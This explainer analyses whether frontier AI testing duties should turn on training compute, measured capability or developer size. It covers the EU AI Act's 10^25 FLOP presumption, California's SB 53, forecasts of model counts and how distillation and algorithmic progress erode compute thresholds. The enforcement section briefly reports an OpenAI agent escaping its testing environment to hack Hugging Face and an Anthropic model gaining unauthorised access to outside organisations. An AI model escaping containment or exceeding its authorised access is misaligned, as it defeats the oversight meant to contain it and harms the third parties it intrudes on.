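# Should AI testing duties depend on a model's capability or its developer's size?

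## What decides whether an AI model must be tested

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence impose duties only when a certain fact is true of a model or its developer. This fact, called the law's coverage trigger, may be the amount of computation used to build the model, the model's measured ability to do something dangerous, or the developer's revenue or research spending. By August 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all had such laws for the most capable general-purpose models, and a draft bill in the US House of Representatives would add a federal one, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

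Lawyers and legislators usually call the most advanced models "frontier models", but the term has no settled meaning, so each law has to define it. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, when a law leaves the term vague, some firms spend money on compliance the law doesn't require, others break the law unintentionally, litigation increases, and the public is less protected.

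### Why laws count computation

Lawmakers ultimately care about risk, meaning how likely a model is to contribute to serious harm and how bad that harm would be. Regulators in some industries write their rules in those terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can yet produce a reliable figure like that for an AI model. The risk depends on what the model can do, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

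Capability is one step removed from risk. A law could apply to any model that gives an amateur real help in, say, making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Researchers measure such abilities with dangerous-capability evaluations, and a law that relied on the results would have a capability trigger. *Legal Considerations* points to two difficulties. Accurate tests are hard to design for a system with so many uses, and nobody can run them until the model exists, so a developer cannot be sure at the planning stage whether the law will apply. The trigger is also somewhat circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing.

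Legislators have therefore relied on proxies, easily measured quantities that stand in for the one that matters. The most common is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, and the American state laws start at 10²⁶, ten times as many.

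Compute is useful as a trigger for testing because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more of it, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions with layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose, especially once developers have a reason to stay under the threshold.

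Koessler and colleagues would use compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, capability to decide when a developer must add safety measures, and risk estimates to help regulators and companies choose the capability levels. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) similarly recommended that California use compute as the initial filter and capability evaluations as a complement. This approach seems sensible, but it depends heavily on the filter, because nobody would have to measure the capability of a hazardous model that falls below the compute threshold.

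Size-based triggers instead depend on the developer's resources, measured by revenue, training cost or research spending. They provide less information about the model and more about who can afford to comply. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses both compute and revenue. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the aim is to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to cause catastrophe, while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems.

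### Testing, publishing and outside checking

People often use the term "AI testing laws" for any of three separate duties. A testing duty requires that the model be assessed for serious risks. A publication duty requires the developer to disclose whatever assessment it made. A duty of outside checking requires someone independent to test the model or examine the developer's own tests. A legislature can impose any one of these duties without the others.

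The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, and to assess and mitigate the risks they find. The American state laws put more weight on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) places transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at the centre of all three. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model. The largest developers must also have a framework that describes, among other things, how they review risk assessments before deployment and how they use third parties, according to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025).

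The content of those assessments is largely up to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie study of how California should carry out SB 53, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. If a law only required publication, a company could comply by running weak tests and describing them accurately.

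For that reason *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the governor's request, treats transparency as necessary but often insufficient without verification. It distinguishes evaluations by the developer (first-party), by contractors the developer hires (second-party) and by people with no commercial tie to the developer (third-party). An outside evaluation is worth less if the evaluator had only a few days with the model, was paid by the developer, or had to keep the results secret.

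An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's September 2025 analysis lists the removal of that requirement among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports a later agreement under which leading labs are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. California has since enacted laws to set up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. In November 2026 the state also recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but this is still a proposal.

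Different testing duties can have different triggers. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes internal evaluation by companies, assessment by qualified third parties, and compulsory government testing before release for models at the "true frontier", with more outside scrutiny as risk grows. A threshold that makes sense for a costly government examination could be much too high for basic tests that a developer runs itself.

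### Missed models and false alarms

A trigger can miss a hazardous model that legislators meant to cover (under-inclusion) or burden a harmless one (over-inclusion). The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax": developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports, and a regime meant for exceptional cases becomes less focused on them.

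A lower compute threshold misses fewer hazardous models but requires testing more harmless ones, and a higher threshold does the opposite. Reducing both errors at once requires a better proxy for hazard, or a second criterion that corrects the first.

Whether a model should be tested depends on the cost of testing a harmless model and the harm from failing to test a hazardous one. Suppose that testing a model costs *c*, that the model has a probability *p* of being hazardous, and that testing a hazardous model would avert harm worth *L*. Testing is worth its cost when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Frontier AI laws address mass casualties or damage on the scale of a billion dollars. If *L* is $1 billion, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hazard justifies spending up to $1 million on tests. This calculation is crude, because tests miss things and nobody knows *p* precisely, but it shows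 why testing can be worthwhile even when a model is unlikely to be hazardous.

*L* also depends on how the developer releases the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights and offer the model as a service, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. If a closed model turns out to be hazardous after release, its developer can add filters, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, which may end the harm from having missed the hazard. An open-weight developer can't do this, because other people have copies on their own machines and can train away the safeguards. Testing an open-weight model after release can do little more than help potential victims prepare.

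*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. It identifies ten gaps in British AI safety policy, listing safeguards for irreversible release separately from pre-release evidence and independent verification.

Testing rules that cover too many models can also reduce the benefits of open models. *The California Report* credits these models with benefits to innovation, competition, privacy and science, and notes that access to the weights lets researchers inspect a model more deeply. Their developers have also been more transparent on average. But researchers mostly start inspecting the weights after release, too late to prevent it. Requiring tests beforehand would sacrifice the benefits only if the cost of testing or the results kept the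 developer from releasing the model.

In a finding in SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### California's yearly review of its definitions

Thresholds also become outdated. American export controls in the 1990s and early 2000s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. *Legal Considerations* describes how ordinary computers kept overtaking the figure, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the metric eventually became useless. The 10²⁶ threshold may become outdated in the same way. When the Biden administration adopted it in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the research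 group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

By 1 January 2027, and once a year from then on, the California Department of Technology must review how SB 53 defines a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and recommend any changes. A frontier developer currently counts as large only if its revenue is above $500 million. The department can only advise the legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the annual recommendations replaced that power.

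The statute tells the department what to take into account:

- **Advance knowledge:** whether a developer can work out, before it starts to train or deploy a model, that the definition will apply to it. Earlier is better.
- **Simplicity:** how complicated it is to determine whether a developer or model falls under the law.
- **Outside verifiability:** whether parties other than the developer can confirm the answer.
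- **Other thresholds:** those in international standards and in federal law. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, California's must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.
- **Stakeholder input:** the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

Together, these criteria favour compute and revenue over measured capability. A developer can forecast compute and look up last year's revenue, but cannot evaluate a model that does not exist yet. The advantage is less clear for verifiability, because anyone can test an open-weight model, whereas outsiders often have to estimate the compute behind a closed one or rely on the developer's figure.

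The list omits how well a definition tracks risk and resists circumvention, both of which LawAI advised California to consider along with clarity and flexibility. The department has some room to consider risk, because its recommendations must reflect technological developments and the scientific literature. But the statute also directs it to keep "large frontier developer" aimed at "well-resourced" developers, so a proposal to drop the size test would be hard to reconcile with that instruction.

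The department accepted comments until the end of May 2026 and told contributors that it might publish every response under their names. By early December it had apparently published neither the comments nor the report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, showed no filing date in August. The state's November proposals on mandatory testing came from the Government Operations Agency and are not part of this review.

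### Four imagined developers

The four developers below are invented to show the effects of a trigger. Their revenue, spending, compute and capability are set so that a developer can be high on one measure and low on another.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Training compute of its model | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | $20 billion | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | Closed weights |
| Funded start-up | $10 million | 2×10²⁶ FLOP | Closed weights; spends $2 billion a year on research |
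| Small open-weight lab | $30 million | 2×10²⁵ FLOP | Open weights; spends $50 million a year on research |
| University group | None | 10²⁴ FLOP | Open weights; distilled model that matches last year's best models on a hazardous task |

The established company is large by any measure, so a trigger that missed it would be hard to defend. The funded start-up relies on investors' money. Its revenue is one two-thousandth of the established company's, but its model took two-fifths as much compute. The small open-weight lab earns three times as much as the start-up, but has a fortieth of the start-up's research budget and used a tenth of the compute. It also gives its weights away, so tests done after release are too late to stop the model from spreading.

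The university group made its model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a stronger model. Distillation passes on much of the stronger model's ability with far less compute, and the group needed only one five-hundredth as much as the established company. If the hazardous task is finding and exploiting software flaws, the model may give an attacker about as much help with it as the best systems of a year ago, even if it is mediocre at nearly everything else. The group also cannot recall the model.

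## Training compute as the trigger: the EU's 10²⁵ rule

Under the EU's AI Act, training compute alone can give a developer a testing duty, whatever its revenue or research budget. Formally, though, the duty depends on capability, and the Act uses compute only to presume what a model can do. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

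### How the Act classifies a model

A provider, roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, first has to work out whether its model is general-purpose, meaning that it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). That definition leaves a lot to judgement, so the Commission added a training compute threshold in July 2025. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video (European Commission, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025, as summarised in SCL, *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, 2025). The Commission's working paper had suggested 10²² FLOP (Orrick, *Guidelines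 on the scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025).

The 10²³ figure is only an indication, because the legal definition depends on the range of tasks a model can perform. A chess program that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would exceed the figure without being general-purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

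Most language models of commercial interest pass this first step. The guidelines discuss eight example models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, or weights, trained with 7.5×10²² to 6.5×10²³ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025). Those are small models by current standards. At this level, the provider must have documentation and a copyright policy but doesn't have to test for serious risks.

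Testing duties begin with the second step, which decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The provider or regulator should evaluate these with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the general-purpose figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

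The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes the class as covering the most advanced models at a given time, or models with an equivalent impact. The Commission expected the models in this class to change as the technology advanced and society adapted to it. However, the 10²⁵ threshold changes only if the Commission acts.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

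Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The two weeks can therefore start before training ends. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that under the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble), providers are expected to know in advance, because training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning.

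A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), so the company's small size or lack of money would be irrelevant. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

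This arrangement places the burden of proof on the provider, who needs test results to meet it. A provider that wins its case will already have done much of the initial testing, so it mainly avoids the duties that continue after release. Providers of models above the 10²⁵ threshold must come forward and justify any exemption, but a hazardous model below it escapes the duties unless its provider volunteers that it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission finds out.

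### What Article 55 requires

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider has four further duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise from developing or using the model;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
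- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

The first two are testing duties, but Article 55 sets no capability level at which the provider must withhold a model. The provider judges the risk and chooses the mitigations, and the AI Office can then challenge those choices. Providers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains the duties in more detail, or show compliance another way.

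### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, the estimate takes one line of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

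6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. Meta would have crossed 10²⁵ after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training, and could have calculated this before it started.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 1.9×10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, for example 4,400 chips running for twelve weeks. Real training runs need more chip-weeks because the chips run below full speed.

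Deciding which computation to count is harder. There is no agreed standard, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, and published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad range of data. The EU's count is wider, because Recital 111 also includes other work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and generating synthetic training data.

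Heim and Koessler opposed the wider count. They argued that researchers had established the link between compute and performance only for pre-training, and that developers would have to repeat the measurement every time somebody fine-tuned a model. They also thought including fine-tuning would make little difference, since it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. But an extra 14% would take a model with 9×10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training over the threshold, to 1.03×10²⁵. The wider count also looks more sensible now than in 2024, because developers have moved more of their computation into the later stages of training.

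### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy. They argue that a law needs an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that compute works better for this than the alternatives.

The argument for using training compute as the trigger starts with scaling laws, the statistical relationships between the compute used to train a model and the errors it makes. More compute predictably lowers error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and people are likely to rely on it more, which makes its failures more serious.

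The practical advantages matter at least as much. Compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate, and can estimate before training, in time to plan tests. Outsiders can check it too, since a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm roughly how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

Evading the threshold by training with less compute also usually produces a weaker model, which is less of a concern to the regulator anyway. This holds only while training methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given ability, though they regard this as general technical progress and not as evasion. The developer's motive makes little difference to a regulator worried about hazardous models.

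Finally, compute tracks cost. A developer that can pay for an enormous training run can probably also pay to test the resulting model, so a compute threshold spares most small companies and universities without referring to revenue. The threshold therefore works partly as a size-based trigger, although it measures spending on one model, not the company's wealth.

Heim and Koessler concede that risk estimates and capability tests would track danger more closely than compute does. But neither is available early enough to serve as the first filter, and nobody knows before a model's release how many users it will have. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece written after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, added that a law relying on measured danger alone would force developers to run expensive evaluations on every new model, including thousands that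 plainly posed no such risk. This is a strong argument against requiring a full biological-weapons evaluation for every model, but a much weaker one against requiring a cheap automated screen.

Safety measures would depend on test results, not on compute, as in Koessler's paper on risk thresholds. Heim and Koessler consider the AI Act largely consistent with this approach, and Article 55 does put testing before mitigation.

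They had the same view of the American rule then in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government, report how they secured the model's weights, and share the results of their adversarial tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. The following month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶. The order therefore ended before any released model was known to have crossed its threshold, although companies may have had to report models still in training. The American state laws still use the 10²⁶ figure.

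### How many models exceed the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, whose database most such forecasts rely on, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates that two of them exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6×10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10²⁶, though it labels the Claude figure speculative.

Much of the list is uncertain because leading developers often don't disclose the size of their models or training data. Epoch marks only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It based many of the others on benchmark scores, estimating a model's compute from how much comparable models had needed to do equally well. When its researchers tested this method on models whose compute they knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They estimated 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU threshold, but the model actually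 took 7.9×10²⁴, which is below it. Epoch lists another 22 models that are probably below 10²⁵ but that it could not confidently rule out.

A researcher with only the finished model often cannot tell whether its training compute exceeded the threshold, which weakens the claim that outsiders can check compute. A regulator can still check it fairly precisely with access to company records or cloud bills.

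The list also doesn't show which models the Act covers, because some of the 33 came out before the duties began and a provider may keep a model off the EU market. In their April 2025 forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) were unsure whether video generators would count as general-purpose. The July guidelines largely answered that by including models that make video from text, which brings in OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo from Epoch's list.

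Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. They expected each year to add more models than the last because total spending on compute was growing so fast. A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected roughly 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027, with about 10 if investment stalled and 80 if it boomed. Epoch counts a base model and its later versions as one model, so a regulator that counted each version separately would get a higher total.

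The forecast date is now weeks away, but Epoch's list stops in mid-2025, so it can't show which scenario came closest. The central projection assumed that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year, from Grok-3's 4.6×10²⁶ in February 2025 to about 2×10²⁷ in February 2026. But in the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶, as the largest known run.

Secrecy may explain some of that gap, but developers also changed their approach. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke with OpenAI's habit of making each generation about a hundred times larger. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. The evidence weakly favours the lower half of Epoch's range. The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP can keep rising even if the largest run stops growing, because it depends on how many developers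 reach that level.

### The dispute over updating the threshold

Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". It does this through a delegated act, which needs no new legislation but which the European Parliament or the member states can block. It can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute figure.

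By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use this power to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the figure reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, left the 10²⁵ figure unchanged, and no decision to change it appears to have followed.

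The case for raising the threshold depends on the purpose of the systemic-risk class. If it is for the most advanced models, a fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are far behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* argued early on that thresholds may have to rise with the frontier to stay focused on it. A higher threshold would also let a small regulator concentrate on fewer models.

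A model doesn't become safer because a competitor trains a larger one. If 10²⁵ FLOP was enough to build a worrying model in 2023, the same amount probably builds a more capable one now, since training methods have improved. Article 51 says the Commission should consider algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware when adjusting the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers need less compute to reach the same ability. Cheaper computation lets more small developers reach the threshold, which Heim and Koessler count as a reason to raise it. They would also raise it if testing showed that models just above it posed little risk, and would consider how well society could withstand an attack.

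Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that moves automatically to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That workload would be manageable, but developers could no longer be sure before training whether the law would apply, because a rival's larger run might raise the threshold before they finished. The rule would also release models from scrutiny as training runs grew, regardless of how dangerous those models were.

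Whether the EU should raise the threshold depends on the purpose of the class. If the aim is to track the most advanced models, it should. If the aim is to test every model above a given level of danger, the EU has little reason to raise it until tests show that models near 10²⁵ FLOP are harmless, or that society has adapted to them. The Commission's explanation mentions both the most advanced models and those with equivalent impact, so it supports either aim.

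### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, says the requests went to more than thirty providers. Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

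OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. In September, a Commission spokesman had said that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

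Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left it unclear whether the Act applied to the Hugging Face breach, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The exemption limits what a compute trigger can cover. A provider may know months ahead that its model will pass 10²⁵, and must notify the Commission, but a model that a company keeps purely for its own research can exceed that figure many times over and remain outside the Act.

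The AI Office also has few people for the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, and Uuk gives about 40 for its safety unit in October. That is roughly one person for each model on Epoch's 2025 list, and the number of models has grown since. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like. So far the public record contains only questions to companies, with no fines or recalls under these rules, so it is too early to say whether the 10²⁵ line leads to better testing.

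### The four developers under the EU rule

Suppose each of the four imagined developers puts its model on the EU market. The rule does not depend on their revenue or research budgets.

| Developer | Training compute | Relative to 10²⁵ | Presumed to need testing? | If the threshold were 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 50 times | Yes | Yes |
| Funded start-up | 2×10²⁶ FLOP | 20 times | Yes | Yes |
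| Small open-weight lab | 2×10²⁵ FLOP | 2 times | Yes | No |
| University group | 10²⁴ FLOP | One-tenth | No | No |

The established company and the start-up have the same duties despite the gap in revenue. That seems right if the duties are meant to find hazards, since the two companies' models are similar in scale and the start-up can pay for tests out of its research budget.

The small open-weight lab is the difficult case. It has to test, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not remove systemic-risk duties. The cost weighs more heavily on a lab that spends $50 million a year on research, but testing before release is also worth more for an open-weight model than for a closed model of equal ability. The lab could contest the presumption with evidence that its model is harmless. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt this lab and still cover the two richer developers.

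The university group's model falls below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, although it matches last year's best systems on a hazardous task. Its 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute is enough to make it general-purpose under the guidelines, but is only a tenth of that threshold. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data would add little. If the stronger model had a trillion parameters and produced 10 billion tokens for the group to train on, this would take about 2×10²² FLOP, or 2% of the group's total. The model could enter the systemic-risk class only because of its measured capabilities or a Commission decision to designate it.

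Catching the group would require a threshold below 10²⁴, which would also cover many other models. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³, about ten times as many as it listed above 10²⁵.

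## Why training compute and capability come apart

Training compute predicts capability fairly well among models built in similar ways at about the same time, but much less well across different years or training methods. The university group's model, which matches last year's best systems on a hazardous task with only 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, is hypothetical, but developers have several real ways to get more capability from the same training compute.

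### Better algorithms and data

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same test score with less computation. They redesign the model's architecture (how its parts connect), better balance the model's size against the amount of training text, and remove duplicates and junk from the data. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had years earlier, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates from GPT models' scores on this exam that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year.

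Estimates of the general rate vary widely. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study put it at about 3× a year for models from 2012 to 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found 16× to 60× for 2023 to 2025. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was 10×, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2× and 50×.

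Researchers usually choose a level of capability and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls from one model to the next. Few models are suitable for this comparison, so one unusual pair can distort the result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless analyst could compound that fivefold monthly gain into an improvement of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, a year. Other researchers fit statistical models to the data, but these often assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false.

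The faster the compute needed for a capability falls, the sooner a compute threshold stops covering models that have it. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for it falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer can reach it with 10²⁵ FLOP after log 10 ÷ log *r* years, and with 10²⁴ FLOP after twice as long.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Reachable at 10²⁵ FLOP after | Reachable at 10²⁴ FLOP after |
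|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60× | MIRI's highest figure | 7 months | 13 to 14 months |

At the low rate, a legislature has time to notice that its threshold is out of date and change it, but at the high rate, models well below the European threshold could have a capability once limited to models above the American one in little more than a year.

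Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms alone explain such fast progress. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a rate of 10× a year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better data, including text generated by other models. The faster estimates therefore already include some of the effects described below, so multiplying them by those effects would count some gains twice.

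### Distillation

Distillation reduces training compute by using a model that another developer has already trained. The smaller "student" model usually needs far fewer examples to learn a skill from a stronger "teacher" than to develop it from scratch. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes, from patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a single skill. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, these smaller models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and orders of magnitude less on MATH,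 a set of competition math problems.

Scores on the two tests also diverge as the student gets smaller. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 97.3% on MATH and 71.5% on GPQA. A student with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on MATH but 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Evidently, a small model can retain problem-solving methods more easily than broad knowledge. Whether distillation can produce a hazardous capability with little compute may therefore depend on which of these the hazardous task requires.

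The distillation itself can take very little compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes about 8×10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold, not counting the compute used to build the student. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on outputs from its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way.

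The university group's result is therefore plausible for one task. If last year's best model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a year of progress at Epoch AI's central rate would reduce the compute needed to match it to 10²⁵ FLOP, and distillation would have to reduce it by another factor of ten. A reduction that large would be surprising across all of the teacher's abilities, but less so for a single one.

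### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

After pre-training, developers now usually train a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Developers use this to build "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained roughly as much on tests like GPQA and MATH as they would have from ten times more compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this improvement, at least on some tests, to the invention of the Transformer, the architecture that nearly all language models now use. It also reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more work into post-training a smaller model.

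Reinforcement learning still adds to the compute total, but how much it improves a model depends heavily on the practice problems. For its latest open-weight model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), DeepSeek kept its existing post-training algorithms and credited essentially all of the gains at that stage to larger and better collections of practice tasks. Two developers could use equal amounts of compute and produce models with very different skills, one good at office work and the other at attacking software. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the rate of progress in post-training, because companies publish so little about it.

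### Extra computation when the model is used

A user can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer. This leaves the weights and the training compute unchanged. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives scores for the company's larger model, V4-Pro, in different modes:
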